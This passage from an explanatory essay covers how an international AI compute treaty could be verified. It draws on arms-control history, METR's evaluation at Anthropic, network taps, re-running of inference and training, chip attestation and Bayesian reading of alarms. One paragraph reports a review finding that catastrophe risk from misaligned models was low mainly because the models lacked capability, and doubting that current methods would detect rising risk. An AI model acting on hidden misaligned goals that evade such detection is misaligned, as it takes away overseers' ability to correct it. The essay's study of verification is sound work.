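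Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to arm less, so it is puzzling that states so seldom agree. Their explanation is that inspections have to reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that they help it to attack. In simplified form, let *a* be the least transparency that would catch cheating in time, and *s* the most that the host can allow before it is less safe than it would be with no agreement. A deal is possible only if

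*a* ≤ *s*.

According to Coe and Vaynman, *a* is usually larger. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, they argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspection even after giving up his forbidden weapons, because what inspectors learned could also help his enemies overthrow him. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, within a day of the inspectors' departure.

In the terms that Vaynman later used with Volpe, AI compute has low distinguishability, which raises *a*, and high integration, which lowers *s*.

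*Managed access* lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the commitment, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists permitted measures, which include covering equipment, removing papers and letting inspectors choose a few buildings at random. It also allows the host to log off its computers, which in a data centre would hide what the inspectors had come to see.

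Random selection adapts better. Suppose a campus of 100,000 H100s has been running for 290 days, which is 29 million chip-days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 2.9 million of them, or a tenth. If the inspectors draw chip-days at random, and the host has to open whichever job each one belonged to, then

chance of hitting the forbidden run = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

after *n* draws. Twenty-nine draws give a 95 per cent chance. Splitting the run into a thousand small jobs wouldn't help the host, because together they would still fill a tenth of the chip-days. The inspectors would see at most 29 jobs instead of the whole company, and for each they need to learn only whether it was training a model and for how many operations. Technical methods might eventually answer those two questions without showing them the job at all. Until then, the inspectors have to recognise a disguised job when they see one,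 which takes some of the access that the scheme was meant to avoid.

Keeping military work in a separate building would protect it further, though the other side would then want proof that the building held few chips.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what outsiders can learn in a frontier laboratory, though it tests the easy case, because Anthropic invited them in. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's list of what it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026),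 includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, test scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The numbers behind this judgement vary a good deal:

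| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Team's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It was much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The data came mainly from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

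The access revealed something the public had not known. In its August public risk report, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by a factor of less than two, Brinsa notes. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and said the company thought a higher figure was plausible. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall.

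It was harder to settle whether this had crossed the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is the point at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its stock-market filing that month, Anthropic described itself as close to the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company was already past it, after reading only the public version of METR's assessment. A treaty with the same threshold would have produced an international dispute, even if all parties had acted in good faith.

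An October review shows what outsiders can conclude with less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Anthropic had a veto over this review and redacted nothing. It heavily redacted the November assessment, which left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

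Newer terms give outside evaluators more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had promised in September, were starting to get their access. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication and can demand redactions only in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

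Some critics don't regard these arrangements as a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has criticised the company in print, finding in a May review (METR, 2026) that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But Gyges is right about withdrawal, and the problem would be worse for foreign inspectors, because the host state could expel them in a crisis, when their own government most needed them.

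Chinese inspectors at Anthropic or American inspectors at DeepSeek would start with less goodwill than METR had. They would also have to convince their own governments, which would not accept a conclusion if the rival had redacted the main evidence for it. A treaty would therefore have to let inspectors share more than METR could publish, at least with a small group of cleared officials at home.

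METR's results also suggest which commitments inspectors could usefully check. After eleven weeks of privileged access, METR could only narrow the rate of AI-driven progress to between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, so a treaty limit on that rate would be nearly unenforceable. The compute records were clear enough for METR to rule out an explanation with confidence. Inspectors who saw the same records could probably tell whether a company had kept to a compute cap, provided the records were genuine. A rival state could not assume that, as METR largely could.

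## Checking what the chips are computing

American inspectors in Hohhot could check whether Huawei's compute records were genuine by reading the code and data themselves, but they would then learn the host's secrets, which managed access is supposed to protect.

A verifier may be able to check what chips have computed without seeing the model or customers' queries. Lawfare explains that cryptographers and computer scientists have found ways for one party to run a program on private data and convince another that the result is valid without showing the data. A treaty would apply this idea to a whole cluster. The host would declare what its chips had run, and the verifier would confirm the declaration.

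### Re-running a random sample

One method is to repeat a small part of the declared work and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would then re-run parts of the declared training to see whether it produced those snapshots.

The method depends on the host committing to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. The host can do this with a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file. The hash doesn't reveal what the file contains, but any change to the file gives a different hash, so the host can't secretly rewrite the file after handing over the hash.

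Cankaya's June 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a verification system that engineers could retrofit to existing data centres. Suppose a data centre in Hohhot is allowed only to answer users' queries with one approved model, and Washington wants to check that it complied in March.

Before March begins, the host files a hash of the approved model, and engineers fit a *network tap* to every cable that connects the cluster to the outside world. Each tap copies the traffic passing through the cable, computes a hash of each query and answer, and sends the signed hashes to the Americans. The host keeps the traffic and records the settings it used for each answer. If the centre handles a billion queries a day, with a thousand tokens each and four bytes per token, the month's traffic comes to about 120 terabytes, which is easy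 to store.

In April the Americans pick 300 answers at random from the list of hashes. The host has to produce those answers and their queries, and it can't make them up now because the hashes would not match. The records go into a closed evaluation facility with no outside connections. A computer there confirms the hashes, loads the approved model and runs each query again to see whether it gets the recorded answer. The facility then issues a report in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, perhaps "300 checked, 300 matched".

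If 1 per cent of the answers had not come from the approved model, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Re-running an answer on a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or two seconds of an H100's time, so all 300 would take ten minutes. At a hundredth of that efficiency, they would take 17 hours.

The evaluation facility is harder to arrange. The Americans need to be able to trust its reports, and the Chinese need it to leak nothing else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart assumed that both sides would have to trust the same computing infrastructure, which they called "a tall order". Cankaya thinks they need to share only simple analogue components, which either side can inspect. Otherwise, the design relies on redundant re-computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring of the building. For example, each side could bring its own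 computer, run the same computation and compare the answers. The design is plausible for a small building, but rival states have not tried it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets two main requirements for a tap. The host must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract the host's secrets from the tap. The design isn't meant to detect secret transmitters in the building, which require physical monitoring, or messages concealed inside legitimate answers.

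### What counts as a match

The same query can give slightly different numbers when it is run twice, even if nobody is cheating, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware and software.

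A dishonest host could blame any mismatch on rounding. If the verifier accepts small differences, the host could also use them to carry hidden information. Statistical tests can limit how much the host hides this way, but can't reduce it to zero.

The differences turn out to be mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on unmodified versions of two widely used inference programs. The results were identical to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

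- the model of chip
- the software versions
- the number format
- the way the model was split across chips
- the batch size, meaning how many queries the chips processed together

Even A100 cards from two different cloud companies gave identical results. The number of other queries in a batch affected the answer, but their content did not, so the host needs to record only one extra integer, the batch size, each time the model runs. A check could then give a simple pass or fail.

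The one exception was some software for compressed models that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, so repeated runs differ. The Chinese model Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable results with one component for compressed models but not with another. Cankaya found that software that adds results this way has become rare, and a treaty could forbid it on monitored chips.

The verifier may not need the same chips as the host. Cankaya built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a small model's calculations on several types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100. However, the program covers only Nvidia chips, and the Horinger site in Hohhot runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Someone would have to describe the Ascend's arithmetic in the same detail, probably with Huawei's help.

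### Re-running part of a training run

A training run is harder to check than a set of answers because each step starts from the result of all the earlier ones. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model takes 10,000 H100s about 2,470 hours to train, and every hour the host saves the parameters and the running totals the training algorithm needs. At 12 bytes per parameter, these snapshots would fill about 12 petabytes.

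The verifier picks an hour at random, loads the snapshot from the start of that hour, repeats the training with the same data and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the host had falsified a tenth of the hours, 29 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. The checks would use 1.2 per cent of the run's compute, and an evaluation facility with 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could complete them in 12 days.

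Auditors can reduce the work further by rerunning only part of the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that divides a model into blocks of layers and records the numbers that pass between them. A customer of a company that trains or runs models can then choose which layers and steps secure hardware will rerun.

Keeping the developer's information secret is harder. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a similar audit for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The audit currently reveals the training states and data batches the auditor needs for each check. A company might show these to a customer but is unlikely to show them to a rival government. A private version would need a proof that covers the whole calculation, including how the algorithm adjusts the parameters, and links it to the sealed records. A proof of only one step would not show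 where that step's starting numbers came from.

The host could in principle supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing anything else about the inputs. No one would then have to carry the records into an evaluation facility. However, these proofs have been too slow to produce. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, from 2024, cites an earlier system that needed more than eight minutes to produce proofs for 20 images, and considers a third-party auditor instead. Producing proofs has since become much faster, but Cankaya's design still relies on re-running calculations and would use proofs only "if and when they become viable".

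### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Re-running a sample can show that the host's list of jobs is correct, but not that it is complete. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend "compute accounting", in which the verifier works out

unexplained chip time = total chip time − chip time used by confirmed jobs.

If confirmed jobs account for 95 per cent of the time on 32,000 H100s over 90 days, the chips could still perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations in the other 5 per cent. That is a twentieth of a 10²⁶ cap, but five times MIRI's cap of 10²⁴.

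Power meters can help narrow the gap, although the amount of computing per kilowatt-hour depends on choices the host controls, including the number format, the speed of the chips and their idle power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared work could fit within a given reading under those conditions. It assumes that nobody can forge the reading and that the declared jobs ran, so a power meter complements re-running but can't replace it.

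A verifier might also try to recognise training from the pattern of power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, so power use can dip every few seconds. When chips are serving users, power use follows demand, which rises and falls over the day. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell workloads apart this way if the state is trying to disguise its work. It might become feasible if the host let the verifier see the code for a while, since the verifier could then learn the power pattern of each permitted job.

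Network taps inside the cluster would provide more direct evidence. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can retrofit taps at different levels of the network, including between machines in the same data centre. Taps at that level could record the data that chips exchange during training, which is also some of the most sensitive information in the building.

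The parties could instead make the links too slow for large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. A connection of 10 megabytes a second could carry 2.5 million tokens a second at four bytes each. But an uncompressed update for a 400-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 22 hours to send, far too long for ordinary training. One group alone would perform only about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, less than half of MIRI's cap.

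The host would have to let people in to install and watch the equipment, but would not have to show them any code. Scher and Thiergart think that small changes to existing technology would be enough, which makes this one of the more practical options. One weakness is that compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut the time needed to send them from 22 hours to 13 minutes. Another is that in reinforcement learning, many of the results that groups need to share are ordinary text, which the connection has to let through. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes for checking inference are too loose to slow training much, but that stricter measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, could gain at least a year.

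### Chips that certify their own work

Some chips can already produce evidence about what they run. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes *trusted execution environments*, isolated areas of a chip that keep private data encrypted or behind restricted access. Before a job starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key from the factory. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved program. Recent Nvidia chips support this process, called *attestation*.

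Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip and its maker. China would have to trust that Nvidia had not given the US government a copy of the keys, and the US would have the same worry about Huawei. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. They describe a more secure design called FlexHEG, in which a separate secure processor monitors the AI chip from inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

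Any device in a data centre is at risk of tampering, since the host owns the building and may have help from an intelligence service. Most designers therefore propose combining sealed enclosures, cameras, hardware that experts from both sides have examined, and comparisons between independent sources such as power readings and network records. They also want skilled outsiders to attack the system before any government relies on it.

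### The pilots of 2026

Researchers have started to build some of this equipment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Their topics included re-running, secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and analogue sensors.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on the method from the Hohhot example. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical test of whether an answer is close enough to the declared model's output to have come from that model. The firm is also developing packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that memory is empty. Amodo has not yet published results from the pilot.

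The second pilot focuses on attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment for two servers, each with eight H100s, in a government-funded research institute that also uses its clusters for ordinary work. Lucid Computing wants to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. A small controller starts before each server, checks its firmware and signs the power readings. The chips attest to the software and model, and a special network card limits and measures traffic without storing its contents. Another computer compares all this with a signed list of jobs and issues a receipt.

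The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the two have committed themselves to publishing the results even if the system fails. Lucid has set these targets for the 18-month project:

- estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10 per cent
- detect any unauthorised move of the chips
- detect network traffic above the approved limits
- fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find

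There are no results yet, and the power target shows how far the method has to go. An error of 10 per cent is negligible for 16 chips, but for 32,000 chips over 90 days it amounts to 10²⁵ operations, enough for ten runs at MIRI's cap. Lucid Computing admits that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid offers qualified researchers free space at a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, for work on power, networks and physical security, but it doesn't guarantee them any AI chips.

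Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that the algorithms for re-running have progressed significantly, but most of the work needed to turn them into a working system has not. Amodo grades the security of the re-running servers, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Attack tests on re-running had not begun.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites recent research on how to measure and reduce the information leaked during six narrow verification tasks. Daley warns that this research does not show that a whole treaty system could protect secrets from a hostile state. Over time, even routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. In the Hohhot example, the Americans would not see any queries, but they could count the hashes to learn how busy the service was, unless the host added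 dummy traffic.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that works inside secure hardware, reads the private files and answers a limited number of questions about them. This limit keeps the leakage to about 80 bits per session, so an adversary would need 200 billion sessions to extract a two-terabyte model. But a laboratory's best ideas take up far less space, and a single yes-or-no answer could confirm that it uses a certain training method. The parties would therefore have to agree on which questions to allow, as well as how many.

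### Six overlapping layers

No single method is reliable enough for a treaty yet, and several proposals therefore combine them. The most systematic is from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews and considers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the task into four parts. A verifier has to confirm that declared models and outputs came about as the host claims, that they have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained work, and that there are no hidden ones. They propose six layers of evidence:

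| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's activity | One side may distrust the supplier | Basic versions in use; chips secure enough for a treaty still to be built |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Hard to prove that the data fit only the declared job | Prototypes; the strongest versions need new hardware |
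| Analogue sensors | Power readings to compare with re-run jobs | Needs a trusted cluster for the re-running | Prototypes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepts and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use |

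Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that states should still build several because each has different weak points. They expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. An agreement signed at the Miami summit would therefore have to rely mainly on people at first, along with chip counts and perhaps slow links.

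Several weak layers can together make detection likely. If each of the six had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but the last three all depend to some extent on someone in the secret project talking, so a government that chose a small and loyal team might defeat all three at once. The other three would then have about a 78 per cent chance between them of exposing the violation, or less if one break-in at the data centre could disable them together.

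## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

Suppose the United States and China have capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and the meters at a Chinese data centre record 12 per cent more electricity than the declared jobs should need. The extra power might be going to a forbidden run, but an ageing cooling plant or a badly set up meter could also explain the reading. American officials have to decide how likely each explanation is, and whether they are sure enough to say that China has broken its promise.

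### From an anomaly to a finding

Ifft (2014) writes in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that a verifier has to ask whether it can detect illegal activity, who decides that an activity is illegal, and what to do about it. The first question is mainly technical and the other two are political. Ifft thinks states have done worst at responding to violations.

The American government keeps monitoring and verification partly separate. Before the Senate votes on a treaty, the State Department reports on whether the United States could verify it, and the intelligence agencies usually assess separately how well they could monitor it. Later the government publishes formal findings on whether other states have complied. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) described the United States as the only country that published such findings.

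Analysts can find a forbidden object without settling whether anyone has broken a treaty. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The American government had not known that East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had any SS-23s. But none of the three was a party to the treaty, as The Foreign Service Journal points out, so American lawyers still had to work out whether the Soviet Union had violated it.

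Allan Krass, a physicist, sorted violations into six kinds in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Each has a plausible equivalent under a compute cap:

| Kind of violation | Krass's example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, for military advantage | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | A secret run far above the cap |
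| Against the spirit of the agreement | American work on space-based missile defence, as Moscow saw it | Many runs that each stop just below the cap |
| Unintended | CIA researchers who kept toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed | A laboratory that forgets to declare a run |
| Making verification harder | Soviet encryption of missile test data | Software that makes re-running unreliable |
| A different reading of the text | A Soviet missile that only Washington classed as "heavy" | A dispute over whether synthetic data counts |
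| No violation, only misread evidence | "Yellow rain" in Indochina | A busy month of customers' queries |

American officials believed the yellow rain was a Soviet toxin weapon, but biologists later concluded it was most likely bee droppings. A public accusation would be the wrong response to most of these cases, and Krass recommends that experts from both sides first try to resolve them in private.

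### Significant violations and warning time

A *significant violation* is one large enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. In the *Conclusion* of the same book, Krass argues that the only standard of verification that has proved workable is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Treating every breach as equally serious would destroy a treaty over minor violations.

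Nuclear inspectors have quantified both parts of this standard. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as eight kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into weapon parts within weeks.

No one has agreed on such numbers for AI. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be a breach but would probably not matter. If only runs of at least 10²⁷ mattered, the verifier would be looking for something like 320,000 H100s running for 90 days and drawing about 450 megawatts, which is much easier to find than the 45 megawatts a 10²⁶ run would draw over the same period. The parties would have to lower the 10²⁷ threshold as training methods improved, which would make violations harder to detect.

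For the time limit, the useful quantity is

warning time = time the violator needs to profit − time the verifier needs to reach a finding.

Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days, and the state needs another 30 to finish the model and put it to use. A satellite detects the site on day 30. Analysts take 20 days to interpret the images, the two governments spend 15 days exchanging questions, and inspectors get in five days later. Washington has its finding on day 70, which leaves 50 days to act. If the first clue had arrived on day 85, the finding would have come on day 125, five days too late.

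Daley writes that a treaty "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after the state has trained and copied the model. Late discovery mattered less for missiles, because a state could still destroy an extra one while inspectors watched. A state can promise to delete a model, but inspectors cannot confirm that it kept no copy. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid challenge procedure, and penalties that the parties agree on in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

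### What an alarm or a silence is worth

The *probability of detection* is the chance that the checks raise an alarm if the state is cheating. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that they raise one if it isn't. To interpret an alarm, officials also need a *prior*, their estimate of the chance of cheating before seeing the evidence.

Take a prior of 5 per cent, a detection probability of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, all for one year. In 10,000 such years, the state would cheat in 500 and comply in 9,500. The checks would raise 450 true alarms and 475 false ones, so

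chance of cheating after an alarm = 450 ÷ (450 + 475) ≈ 49 per cent.

The checks would stay silent in 50 of the cheating years and 9,025 of the honest ones, so

chance of cheating after silence = 50 ÷ (50 + 9,025) ≈ 0.6 per cent.

An alarm from a good system is therefore about as informative as a coin toss on the question of guilt, although it has raised suspicion tenfold. That would justify a request to visit the site, but hardly an accusation. Other assumptions, with the same false-alarm rate, give:

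| Prior | Probability of detection | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 34% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 90% | 89% | 4.3% |

Two officials can trust the same meters and still disagree about an alarm if one initially put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent and the other at 30. Krass warned that states tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already believe. Some influence from prior beliefs is reasonable, since a state with a record of cheating deserves more suspicion. But the official who started at 30 per cent should be able to justify that estimate, and should lower it when the checks keep finding nothing.

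A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose officials follow up the alarm with another method that is just as accurate and shares none of the first one's weaknesses. A second alarm raises the chance of cheating from 49 to 94 per cent, while no alarm lowers it to 9 per cent. If both alarms come from the same faulty meter, or from two agencies that have talked to the same informant, the chance stays at 49 per cent.

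Adding methods also adds false alarms. Take the earlier example of six independent layers of evidence, each with a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and give each a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The parties could treat one alarm as enough for a finding, or insist on two:

| Rule | Violations caught | False alarms in honest years | Chance of cheating after a finding (5% prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
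| Any one layer | 95% | 26% | 16% |
| At least two layers | 77% | 3% | 55% |

Under the first rule, an honest state would face an accusation about once every four years. Krass expected a similar problem with a system designed above all to guarantee detection, which would pick up too much, accumulate ambiguous findings and undermine the confidence it was supposed to build. A sensible treaty could use both rules, with one alarm leading to private questions and two to a challenge visit.

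It is harder to prove that a secret project doesn't exist than that it does, which Harack, Trager and colleagues call an "asymmetric burden of proof" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. One confirmed undeclared cluster settles the matter, but inspectors who find nothing in the buildings they visit can't rule out a project in the others. How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the checks were to detect a project if there was one. If that chance is 50 per cent a year, a year of finding nothing lowers a 5 per cent suspicion to below 3 per cent, and a second independent year lowers it to below 1.5. But if the state has hidden its chips somewhere the checks can't reach, finding nothing for ten years is no more reassuring than finding nothing for one.

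Negotiators can choose limits that make the evidence a little easier to judge. Krass prefers complete bans to numerical limits for verification, because under a ban a single sighting of the prohibited item is enough to show a breach. Under a compute cap, an inspector who finds a large cluster training a model still has to work out how many operations the training has used.

### Three inspections or seven

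In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Under the proposed treaty, inspectors would therefore visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

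Neither side based its number of inspections on seismology alone. The American demand had fallen from 20 in 1960 to seven by February 1963, according to TIME's chronology of the talks. Moscow proposed three in 1960, withdrew the idea in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", and then returned to two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials disagreed among themselves about how many they needed. Washington said the Soviets could hide underground tests below five kilotons, but The Harvard Crimson wrote at the time that better seismology had made the demand for seven look unwarranted.

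How much the difference mattered depended on what kind of cheating Washington feared. If there had been, say, 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, they would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding a single secret test with three visits and a 10 per cent chance with seven. Their chances of finding at least one of ten tests would have been 37 and 68 per cent. Someone who thought one small test was harmless could therefore have accepted a low number of visits, but someone who thought it intolerable should have rejected even seven.

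Western governments also worried that weak controls would set a bad precedent for later treaties, according to ADST (2016), an American association that collects diplomats' recollections. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The American and British envoys replied that, as a first step, they would accept a ban without inspection on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces part of their telegram). Three weeks later the governments signed a treaty banning tests in those three environments. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

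An AI treaty might limit training only at large sites that governments can see from orbit, because checking small or scattered sites would require intrusive inspection. Developers would then have a reason to scatter their training, much as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty led countries to move nuclear testing underground.

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) explains why the standard moved so much. Agreement on verification came when the important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and believed that workable checks would not be too burdensome. Players who didn't want a treaty made the real difficulties worse to block it. One such difficulty was that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how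 hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Science limited how far either side could go, but it didn't determine how much risk to accept.

Gallagher's explanation is hard to test, because a government that dislikes a treaty and one that honestly doubts the monitoring will both blame verification. Later talks give the explanation some support. *The politics of verification* (*Science & Global Security*, 1993) concludes that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw, and that the main obstacle was that several American administrations were unwilling to limit testing further.

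Those talks also show how an honest measuring error can lead to an accusation. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. American analysts had estimated the size of Soviet explosions partly from how shock waves travel under Nevada, where the hotter rock below weakens them more, so a bomb of the same size looked bigger when it went off in Kazakhstan. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its own site, which helped both calibrate their instruments. American and Chinese engineers could do the same with a training run of known size on Ascend chips before either government had reason to accuse the other.

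### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of what Iraq still had. UN inspectors returned in November for the first time since 1998 and left in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country for over a year.

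| | Intelligence estimate, October 2002 | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | No evidence of a revival | The programme had ended in 1991 |
| Chemical | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | No stockpile, but old weapons unaccounted for | No stockpile, only scattered shells from before 1991 |
| Biological | An active programme with mobile factories | No mobile factories, but doubts about old anthrax | No stockpile and no mobile factories |
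| Missiles | A few dozen hidden Scuds, and work on forbidden ranges | A new missile exceeded the permitted range | No Scuds, but plans for longer-range missiles |

The agencies were wrong about nearly everything except Iraq's missile work. Some American analysts had dissented, mainly on the nuclear programme. The inspectors came closer to the truth, after more than 700 visits by the chemical and biological teams alone, but they did not declare Iraq free of banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led those teams, told the Security Council that nobody should assume unaccounted-for weapons existed, but that nobody could rule it out, and he asked for some more months.

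Iraq had secretly destroyed most of these weapons in 1991 and kept poor records. Inspectors subtracted what Iraq could prove it had destroyed from what it had made, which left hundreds of tonnes unaccounted for. Many governments took this to be a hidden stockpile. A count of AI chips could go wrong in the same way if owners scrapped chips without keeping records.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories came largely from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. American analysts gave great weight to his hundred or so reports without being able to question him properly. Because the reports all came from him, a Bayesian analysis should count them as a single check. Ifft uses Curveball to illustrate how much trouble a vague allegation can cause when the accused has to prove a negative.

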